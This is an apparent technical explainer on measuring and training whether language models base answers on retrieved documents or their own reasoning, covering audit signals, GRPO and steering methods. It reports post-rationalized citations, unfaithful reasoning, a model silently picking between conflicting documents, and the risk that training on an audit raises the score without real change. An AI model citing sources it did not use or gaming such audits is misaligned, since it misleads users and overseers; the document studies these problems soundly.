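# Training models to base their answers on evidence, using internal audit signals

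## What an evidence-to-answer pathway is, and where training can act on it

When a language model answers a question, its input often includes evidence for the answer: a document retrieved by a search tool, an image, or reasoning the model has just written. The model can answer correctly without using this evidence, so a correct answer does not show whether the model used it. Some researchers therefore measure how much an answer depends on its evidence and use the measurement to train the model.

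*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The search step returns one document that states the capital is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have recalled the answer from training and then attached a document that agreed with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, gives both the same score.

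Whether a model read its answer in the document or recalled it from training matters when the document is newer than the training data, or when a doctor or lawyer treats the citation as the source of the claim. Recalling an answer like "Berlin" does no harm.

Changing the documents can show that a cited source played no part in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the input. Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved with the pasted words in 9 to 15 percent of the cited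 sentences. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the cartoon summary could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, because the summary now contained the words.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer in a stack updates these lists in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token. It selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

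Attention is the operation that moves information from one token's position to another's. Each layer derives three further lists from a token's activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions:

O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. The rest of each layer processes each position separately, so anything the document contributes to the answer has to pass through attention at some layer.

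Training sets the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what every layer computes. *Learning to Remember* (2026), an overview of memory in language models, locates lasting facts in the weights and short-lived information about the current text in activations and attention caches. Researchers test whether a model has stored a lasting fact by asking about it without supplying the document. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known version of this test, in which the model completes sentences such as "Dante was born in ___".

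Recall can be partial. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on 2,146 prompts with no conflicting document, to distinguish models that follow a document from models that lack the fact. Small models could seldom produce an answer such as the author of a book, but when offered the right name and a random one, they scored at least 50 percent in every category. The paper presents this as a sign that the weights favor the right name, though guessing would also score 50 percent.

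### Pathway, shortcut and audit signal

An evidence-to-answer pathway is the chain of computation inside the model through which the evidence changes the answer. In the Berlin case, attention carries information from the word "Berlin" in the document to the position where the model produces its answer, and later layers raise the probability of "Berlin".

A shortcut is any route to the answer that bypasses the evidence. The words "capital" and "Germany" in a question may be enough for the model to answer "Berlin" from its weights. Shortcuts can also occur without memorized facts. In a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, the steps are the evidence, and the model takes a shortcut if it would have given the same answer without them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, look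 for this by cutting the reasoning off early and making the model answer. If the probability of its eventual answer is already about as high as it will be after the full reasoning, the rest of the text contributed little.

An audit signal is a measurement of how far an answer depends on its evidence. Researchers obtain it by intervening on the model or its input, or by reading the model's internal states. A simple one compares the answer's probability with and without the document:

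D = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

If the probability of "Berlin" is 0.98 with the document and 0.49 without it, D is about 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If the probability without the document is 0.97, D is about 0.01. *EDIT* (2026), a method for models that grade student work, applies the same idea to each reasoning step. It masks the marking rule, the student's answer and the earlier reasoning one at a time and records how much harder the step becomes to predict.

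A low D does not prove that the model ignored the document. The model can read the answer in the document and recall it from memory in parallel, and either may be enough, so recall can still supply the answer when the document is deleted. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their test of a faithful citation. Under that test, altering the relevant information in the document should change either the statement or the process that produces it, which may switch to memory. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the document makes reading and recall favor different answers, which deletion does not do.

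### Correct, plausible and faithful

An answer is correct if it matches the truth. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it coherent and convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

The post-rationalized citation for Berlin has the first two properties but lacks faithfulness. A citation can also be faithful when the answer is false. For example, a retrieved document might wrongly name Bonn as the capital, and the model might read it, answer "Bonn" and cite it. Training a model to depend on its evidence therefore does not prevent errors that come from bad evidence.

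Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language-model research has overemphasized plausibility, and warn that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation could treat a patient wrongly. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found that some explanations in a medical question-answering task were misleading about which evidence had affected the decision. She had a second model change individual facts in each question, estimated how much each change affected the answer, and compared the results with the facts that the explanation presented as influential.

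*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that some authors use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the output and the user's input, while others use it to mean agreement between the written reasoning and the model's internal process. A post-rationalized citation can be faithful in the first sense, since the document does support the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

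Reasoning can have a causal effect on an answer without being fully faithful. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses "saliency" for the measurable contribution of reasoning tokens to the answer, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, an answer might depend on one stray number in a long argument, while a reader takes the argument itself to be the basis. Most audit signals measure this kind of dependence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* regards validating the available proxies for the model's decision process as an open problem, because no one can observe that process directly and the proxies rest on different assumptions.

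### Four places where an audit signal can enter

Training changes the weights in many small steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), writes several training methods in one form. For a question q and a response o, the step is an average over the response's tokens of

cₜ × ∇ log p(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

The gradient ∇ log p gives the direction in which to change the weights to make token t more likely. The coefficient cₜ sets the size of the change and whether it makes the token more or less likely. The designer chooses the data, the reward, and the rule that turns rewards into coefficients. An audit signal can act on any of these or through a separate term.

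- Choice of training data. A developer can keep only responses that an audit found to depend on the document, or select questions that the model cannot answer from memory. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning examples, before reinforcement learning, made answers depend more on the reasoning. They chose the examples for quality, not by an audit score.
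- A differentiable loss term. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and the developer adds the audit to it with some weight λ: total loss = task loss + λ × audit loss. This works only if the audit varies smoothly with the model's weights, so that calculus can supply a correction for each weight. GRPO already has a term of this sort for another purpose, a penalty (the KL penalty) on drifting away from a reference copy of the model.
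- A scalar reward. The audit yields one number per response, which the developer adds to the outcome reward. It need not be differentiable, so it can involve deleting a document and running the model again. Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their test into such a reward, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the pasted words.
- Weights on tokens. The audit decides which tokens get the credit for a good response. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a response the same coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step and credits a token with the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Scores for dependence on evidence could play the same part.

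Höth and colleagues' method shows why the loss term and the scalar reward need separate entries. They suppress attention to the reasoning text with a mask, then adjust the mask by gradient descent until the answer regains its probability. They use the mask's average value as a reward. The gradients update the mask but not the model's weights, so the procedure gives the model only a single number to learn from.

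All four routes leave a mark on the weights, whereas steering and decoding fixes act on a finished model while it runs.

### What GRPO learns from four responses

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, and compares it with the rest. The result is the response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

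If three of four responses to the Berlin question are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The three correct responses get the same advantage even if two came from reading and one from recall.

If all four answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes exactly zero to the gradient, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. The outcome reward for these four answers therefore gives the model no training signal about how it reached them.

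An audit signal restores the difference in reward between reading the document and recalling the answer. The table shows a hypothetical case in which two responses came from reading and two from recall, and a perfect audit adds 0.5 to the reward for reading.

| Response | Route | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with audit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
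| 2 | reading | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 3 | recall | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| 4 | recall | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 |

A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages as 0.5, because dividing by σ cancels the bonus's size. So when all the answers are correct, even a weak audit signal determines the whole update, and so does its noise if the audit is unreliable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares the original GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be ±0.25 for the 0.5 bonus and ±0.005 for the 0.01 bonus.

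Groups with equal rewards are common. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G responses is all correct or all incorrect with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For p = 0.9 and four responses, that is 66 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate a rate of 44 percent for groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples further questions until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 42 to 50. Discarding these groups makes sense when only correctness matters, but it removes the groups in which an audit could compare different routes to the same correct answer.

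An outcome reward can still indirectly favor reading the document. If the responses in a mixed group that read it are right more often than those that rely on recall, the reward reinforces reading on average. How often this happens depends on the questions and on how accurate recall is. The results so far are not encouraging. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one of four datasets. The test could reliably detect only shifts of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

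Yu and colleagues followed a 3-billion-parameter model through outcome-reward training on 40 reasoning tasks. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. Dependence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On some tasks, the answer hardly depended on the reasoning by the end of training, and the reasoning was too vague for a second model to recover the answer from it. A model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better on these tasks.

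## Measuring whether an answer depends on its evidence

A developer who wants to train a model to depend on its evidence first has to measure that dependence. The choice of measurement follows from the claim under test. Three claims are common:

- Necessity: the model would not have given the answer without the evidence. The test removes or changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes.
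- Sufficiency: the evidence is enough to produce the answer. The test adds the evidence to an input on which the model otherwise answers differently.
- Mediation: the effect of the evidence on the answer passes through a particular internal state, such as the activations at one layer. The test changes that state and leaves the input alone.

A document can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. For example, a model may read in a document that Berlin is the capital of Germany, when it would have recalled this anyway. A reward for necessity would penalize the model for already knowing the answer.

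After settling on a claim, the developer chooses a measurement and a control for it. The available measurements fall into four families.

### Deleting or replacing the evidence

The simplest tests change the input. Deletion gives the score D from the previous section, and replacement gives a similar score:

R = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question, altered document)

Suppose the probability of "Berlin" is 0.90 with the document, 0.85 without it, and 0.80 with a document that names Bonn as the capital. D is then 0.06 and R is 0.12. "Berlin" is still the most likely answer when the document contradicts it, so the answer must come mostly from the question and the weights, which points to recall. The table compares this case with three other hypothetical ones.

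| | Recall | Reading | Reading and recall | Disruption by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document names Berlin | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No document | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Document names Bonn | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| R | 0.12 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.06 |

When the model relies on reading, the probability drops sharply whether the passage is removed or replaced. When it can both read and recall, only replacement reveals its reliance on the document. The last column shows a false alarm: a model told to answer from "the passage below" may decline to answer when there is no passage, even though the passage's content hardly affects its answer.

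Deletion can also mislead in the other direction, because the probability without a document can overstate how much a model would recall with one present. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024), who put passages before questions that six models could answer from memory. The models dropped the remembered answer in over 60 percent of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. An irrelevant document is therefore a better baseline than no document.

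A test that replaces a fact in a document should change as little else as possible. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, generates real and fictitious versions from the same templates, because rewriting a passage can also move the evidence or change the reasoning the question requires. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a method for storing a document in added weights, makes two copies of a passage that differ in one invented name, number or date. Nothing the model learned in training favors either value, so if it gives the right one for each copy, the document was sufficient to produce the answer. A separate test uses a document that contradicts a fact the model learned in training, to show whether the document can override recall.

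The choice of false value affects the result too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models candidate answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct result is 127). Models adopted a candidate more readily if they had already considered it probable. Kawada and Kellis describe the outcome as

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [p₀(v) / p₀(y)] + φ

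where v is the proposed answer, y is another answer, p₀ and p are the probabilities before and after the evidence arrives, and φ is the push from the evidence. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have w = 1. In nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. R therefore depends on how probable the replacement was beforehand as well as on the push from the document.

Deletion and replacement do not locate the pathway inside the model. A low R could also mean either that the model ignored the Bonn document or that it read the document and rejected it. Cutting a chain of thought off early is a form of deletion, so it has the same limits.

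### Blocking or tracing attention

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. Recording how much weight a head puts on the document takes almost no extra compute during a normal run, but a high weight does not show that the document affected the answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a head that concentrates its weight on the answer's position in a passage, reliably enough to be used to find the source of an answer. The same head still does this when the model answers from memory instead of from the passage.

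Researchers have argued for years over whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that Jain and Wallace found they could often change text classifiers' attention with little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not fully rule out attention as an explanation.

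Blocking attention gives causal evidence of whether an answer depends on a passage. An attention knockout, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes it, sets the chosen attention scores to the lowest possible number before the softmax, so that their weights become zero and the remaining weights still add up to one. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) used this to stop the answer options in multiple-choice tests from attending to the passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 49.6 percent on RACE-H, a reading-comprehension set, but only from 96.3 to 89.9 percent on SciQ, a set of science questions. The drop on SciQ could be smaller because the model recalls general science knowledge.

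An answer can depend on evidence even if blocking attention to that evidence barely lowers accuracy, because the information can reach the answer through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question in models that handle images and text, and accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. Early layers had already copied the question's content into the tokens between the question and the answer, and the answer position could still read those. Blocking attention this way therefore measures only the direct connection. A sensible control blocks the same number of randomly chosen tokens, since blocking any attention disturbs the model to some degree.

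### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A simple version averages the activations for each of two groups of examples, such as answers from document 1 and answers from document 2, and takes the direction from one average to the other. It then scores a new example by how far its activations lie along that direction. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a random example from one group scores above a random example from the other. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

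Once trained, a probe needs no second run of the model, which makes it attractive as a training signal. A developer can train one to predict the effect of deleting a document. But a probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. Kawada and Kellis found that some models correctly rejected a candidate answer when asked to check it, then adopted it when answering. On logic problems, these models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the candidates they had correctly rejected.

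To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers can steer the model by moving its activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. Steering by the same amount along a random direction serves as the control. Kawada and Kellis could decode the verdict on a candidate from Llama's activations, but steering along that direction left Llama's decision effectively unchanged. Steering along the corresponding direction in Gemma did change the decision, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

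### Swapping internal states between two runs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether an internal state mediates the effect of the evidence on the answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the evidence, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and lets the later layers recompute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the result with the log odds of the two answers, here z = log [p(Berlin) / p(Bonn)].

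Suppose a model that relies on reading gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.90 and "Bonn" 0.05 when it has the Berlin document, so z is 2.89. With the Bonn document, the probabilities are reversed and z is −2.89. The total effect of changing the document, T, is 5.78. If copying the activations at one position and layer from the Berlin run into the Bonn run raises z from −2.89 to 0, the effect of this swap, G, is 2.89. This is half of T, so those activations are enough to produce half of the document's effect.

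If the model relies on recall, the two documents produce similar answers, so T is small and there is little effect to trace. Copying the last state before the output always gives G = T, because the output depends only on that state. This is useful for checking the code but provides no information about the route. At earlier positions, G is not strictly a share of T and can exceed it. In Pythia-410m, swapping the states at two words in a movie review produced about 120 percent of T.

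### Evidence for separate pathways

Basu and colleagues used a form of patching to find which components Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 use for reading and for recall. To test reading, they took a passage that places the Space Needle in Seattle and changed the city to New York, so a model could get "New York" only from the passage. To test recall, they replaced the city with something unrelated, such as a dash, and the models answered from memory. They copied activations from a run on corrupted text, one component at a time, and recorded how far the original answer's probability fell.

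About ten attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect in reading, while recall involved more than 30. The two groups shared few components. MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, mattered more for recall. Disabling the reading components also lowered accuracy on three other question-answering datasets more than disabling random components did.

The odd passages in the recall condition may explain part of the difference between the two sets. Two further experiments avoid this problem by intervening on the recall condition. Strengthening attention to the relevant spot in the passage made the models answer from the passage on 92 percent of the questions, and disabling the main recall MLPs did so on 68 percent.

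In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was false, using twelve models and four sets of questions. They blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". If the probe's prediction flipped, they called the example question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored.

This grouping guarantees that the two kinds differ under the knockout, so the stronger evidence comes from other tests. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question, predictions flipped far more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones. When they removed the question and kept only the answer, predictions for answer-anchored examples hardly changed. Blocking random words in the question had a negligible effect. A second probe, using the unaltered activations,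 could tell the two kinds apart with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 across three models.

The models in this study answered without documents. Question-anchored examples had higher accuracy and were about better-known people and things, so a signal that depends on the question can appear when a model is recalling a fact from memory. The study also traces how a probe classifies an answer, not how the model produced it. A developer who used such a probe to reward truthful answers would not be rewarding the model for using a document.

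In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) tested a setting closer to retrieval by giving a small model, Qwen 0.8B, two documents with incompatible answers to the same question. A direction in the activations at layer 13 showed which document the answer followed, with an AUROC of 0.994 on new examples. This still worked when they swapped the order of the documents, so the direction did not just encode position.

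The probe worked best on the tokens where the model states its answer, so it might have been detecting the answer as the model wrote it. Steering the model's activations provides the causal evidence that the probe result lacks. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5 percent of 200 cases. Pushing the activations one way raised this to 74.7 percent of the cases with a clear choice, and the other way lowered it to 32.2 percent. A random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 percent. The effect was much weaker in a second model, Gemma 3 1B, where steering changed which source the model followed in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

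A model can choose between conflicting documents without reporting that they conflict. When Assefa and Cho told Qwen to mention any disagreement between the documents, it did so in only 35.3 percent of 1,500 responses. Its text alone would therefore be a poor record of which evidence it had weighed. The study covers two small models and short factual conflicts, and larger models may handle them differently.

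### How a learned intervention can create the effect it reports

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is used to find which part of a state carries a piece of information. It trains a direction so that swapping only the part of the state along it changes the output as desired. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such a swap often changes the output more than swapping the whole state does. In six small models, this happened at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, each a phrase of the input at one layer. They also examined the last state before the output in fourteen models. In 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could exceed the total effect T, the learned direction did.

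A part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest of the state pushes the output back. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and g the direction in which z rises fastest. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state changes z by g · Δ, and swapping the part along a direction d of length one changes it by

e(d) = (g · d)(d · Δ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. With Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only the part along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and swapping the rest has an effect of −0.207. If g is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping the part along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. A method trained to maximize the effect will choose the halfway direction, even when the state as a whole contributes nothing.

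The training objective accounts for most of the excess. With the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, the learned direction at the last state typically produced an effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same starting directions to match T, the typical effect was within 3 percent of T. The excess persisted on held-out prompts from one benchmark, RAVEL, where the learned direction exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases in which this was possible.

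A learned direction can also work through a route the model barely uses. In a movie review, swapping the whole state midway through Qwen2.5-0.5B at one verb gave 0.09 T, while the learned direction gave 0.86 T. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 89 percent of the direction's effect, so the direction worked mainly by changing where the model attends.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect at the same location beside any learned effect. They measure the whole-state effect for the location alone and together with one other part of the input, and take the larger value as the reference. If the learned effect exceeds this reference, the excess is not extra evidence about the location. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, the learned effect is no evidence that the model uses the location. An audit of evidence use concerns what the model does without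 the intervention, and the whole-state swap measures this more directly. Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that learned effects beyond the reference can still reveal latent causal structure.

The reference can miss effects that depend on a combination of three or more parts of the input. The experiments also tested swaps rather than steering, on tasks such as grammar, sentiment and factual recall, in models without instruction training. Assefa and Cho computed their direction from a difference of averages instead of training it to maximize an effect. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, swaps along difference-of-averages directions mostly stayed close to the whole-state effect. But Assefa and Cho added their direction to the activations instead of swapping states, so a random direction is still the relevant control for their result.

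## Choosing between post-hoc intervention and training

If the measurements show that a model often answers from memory when it has a document that should decide the answer, the developer can train the model to use the document, or leave the weights alone and correct the model each time it runs. The second option is called post-hoc intervention, and it can act on the activations, the attention, the output probabilities or the finished text.

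### Steering activations

Activation steering adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations at a chosen layer:

h ← h + c × v

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the vector and c is its strength. As with the simple probe in the previous section, v can be the difference between the average activations on examples where the model follows the document and those on examples where it relies on memory.

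A steering vector that always pushes the model toward the document causes errors when the document is irrelevant to the question. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several steering methods on questions with supporting documents. All of them raised accuracy when the document contradicted the model's memory, and most lowered scores only slightly on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. But every method significantly reduced accuracy when the document was distracting.

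In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a note that changed one fact, then asked about the note's subject and about other subjects. The model wrongly applied the note to 39.2 percent of the questions about other subjects. A general vector favoring the evidence raised that share to 43.5 percent.

They then trained two vectors for each note, one for adopting it and one for ignoring it, without changing the model's weights. A gate chose between the vectors by checking whether the model's activations on the question matched the note's subject. Wrong use of the note fell to 7.5 percent, and correct use on reworded questions rose from 88.2 to 96.7 percent. The gate mattered more than the exact vectors. One pair averaged over all 300 notes did about as well as the separate pairs, as long as each note kept its own gate.

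Steering works better for some tasks and models than for others. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered code-writing models toward either the prompt or their memory, and success depended on the task and on which source the vector favored. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make three models acknowledge a cue in the question that suggested a wrong answer. Steering did this reliably only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B. The paper also considers whether steering increases acknowledgment by making a model rely more on the cue, which would be harmful.

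### Steering how an answer reads the reasoning

The evidence can also be the model's own reasoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied models that write a long reasoning trace and then a short answer. For each answer token i, they calculated the average position in the trace that it attends to:

yᵢ = Σⱼ tⱼ Pᵢⱼ

where tⱼ is the position of reasoning token j, from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives it. In correct solutions, yᵢ usually moved forward through the trace as the answer progressed, and attention kept returning to a few key steps. Three annotators checked 200 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B and agreed on 197. They saw this pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

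Chen and colleagues scored solutions on this pattern and on whether the attention fell on sound steps. They built a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring correct solutions and low-scoring incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vector raised the model's accuracy from 85.8 to 88.4 percent. Across three models and three datasets, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points.

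The same technique reached 87.5 percent accuracy on GSM8K without the attention scores, so most of the gain came from steering toward correct solutions in general. Higher accuracy also does not show that the answers depend more on the reasoning. To test that, a developer would have to alter a step in the trace and see whether the steered model's answer changes.

### Raising attention to the evidence

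Attention reweighting increases the share of attention that goes to chosen tokens. One way is to add a constant b to their attention scores before the softmax, which multiplies their weight by k = eᵇ relative to the other tokens. If the evidence had a share s, its new share is

s′ = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With s = 0.2 and k = 4, the evidence's share of attention rises from 20 to 50 percent. The share for everything else, including the question and instructions, drops from 80 to 50 percent, so a large increase can make the model neglect them.

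Steering attention also requires choosing which tokens to emphasize. In PASTA (2024), the user highlights them, while in AutoPASTA the model picks the sentence to emphasize, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that highlighting the middle of a long input improved recall there, where models usually do worse than at the beginning or end. Basu and colleagues got models to answer from the passage this way, but their result is a best case because they knew where the answer was.

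### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write it as

q(y) ∝ p(y | document) × [p(y | document) / p(y | no document)]^α

where q(y) is the new probability of the next token y and α sets the strength. The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the deletion score D from the previous sections, applied to one token.

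For example, a document might name a company's new director, Ito, while the model's training data named the old one, Ng. Suppose Ito has a probability of 0.2 without the document and 0.4 with it, and Ng has 0.8 and 0.6. With α = 1, Ito scores 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.80 and Ng scores 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45. After rescaling, Ito has a probability of 0.64 and becomes the answer. If the document is wrong, the same calculation replaces a correct answer with a false one.

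CAD can reduce accuracy even when the document is correct. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B correct documents for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, CAD at α = 1 cut exact matches from 31.6 to 14.8 percent. CAD also exaggerates the document's effect on when the model stops writing. Llama3-8B often gave the right name and then kept copying from the document, while Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

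Later versions vary the strength. AdaCAD increases it when the two sets of probabilities differ more, and *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) describes a method that first predicts whether there is a conflict and decodes normally if there is none. Jiang and colleagues' method shifts the output toward the document when the document makes the model more confident in its top choice, and toward memory otherwise. When memory was right and the document wrong, ordinary decoding gave the right answer in 1 to 5 percent of cases across four models, CAD in less than 1 percent, and their method in 16 to 33 percent. But it also cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions from 60.4 to 48.4. Confidence is a weak guide to which source is right, because a false document that is very clear can also make the model confident.

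### Detecting and rewriting unsupported claims

Detect-and-rewrite works on the finished answer. A program splits the answer into claims, and a checker, usually another language model, compares each claim with the document. If the answer gives a company's founding year as 1996 and the document gives 1998, the checker flags the claim, and a model corrects or deletes it. The program may then check the new version.

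This makes the text agree with the document, which is enough for many users. It does not test how the model reached a claim, so a post-rationalized citation like the one for Berlin would pass. The checker can also miss an unsupported claim or change a true one to match a faulty document.

### Cost, access and side effects

| Approach | Extra work per query | Access needed while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
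| Steering | An addition for each steered token, plus any gate | Activations |
| Attention reweighting | Finding the evidence and changing the scores | Attention scores |
| Context-aware decoding | A second run of the model for each new token | Probabilities for all possible tokens |
| Detect-and-rewrite | Checking every claim and rewriting some | Text only |
| Training | None | None |

Some decoding methods require less computation than CAD. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for instance, raises the probability of tokens that the document supports and reports minimal overhead. Training has a large upfront cost, so the choice depends partly on query volume. If training costs $5,000 and an intervention adds $0.001 to each query, training becomes cheaper after five million queries.

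Outside customers of a closed model often see only its text, so rewriting is the only method they can use. The model's owner can use any of the methods, but has to keep the intervention working every time the software or model version changes.

Post-hoc interventions are easy to reverse. Zhao and Wu's system removes its changes after each response, and a developer can compare the model with and without them on the same question. But anyone who runs the weights without the intervention gets the model with its original fault. The effects of training stay in the weights, so undoing them means restoring an older copy, unless the developer trained a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter, which they can detach.

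In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare steering with training and prompting. They recommend training the weights for changes that should be permanent and apply broadly, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. They warn that full fine-tuning can damage other abilities, and that a steering vector can alter unrelated behavior because activations encode many concepts at once. They base their ratings of the methods on a reading of earlier work and describe these ratings as indicative.

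Each intervention has to be tested on unfamiliar inputs. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) chose steering settings on documents with one swapped name and found that they also helped on more complex invented documents. The drop in accuracy with distracting documents shows that success on one kind of conflict does not guarantee success in other situations. Training can fail in the same way if every training document is relevant and correct.

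### What happens to the audit signal

Training on an audit signal changes the weights in whatever way raises the signal, even if the model doesn't use the evidence any better. This is the main argument for keeping an audit out of training. Post-hoc methods leave the weights fixed, so the underlying model cannot adapt to the audit, and a change in the score after an update is still informative.

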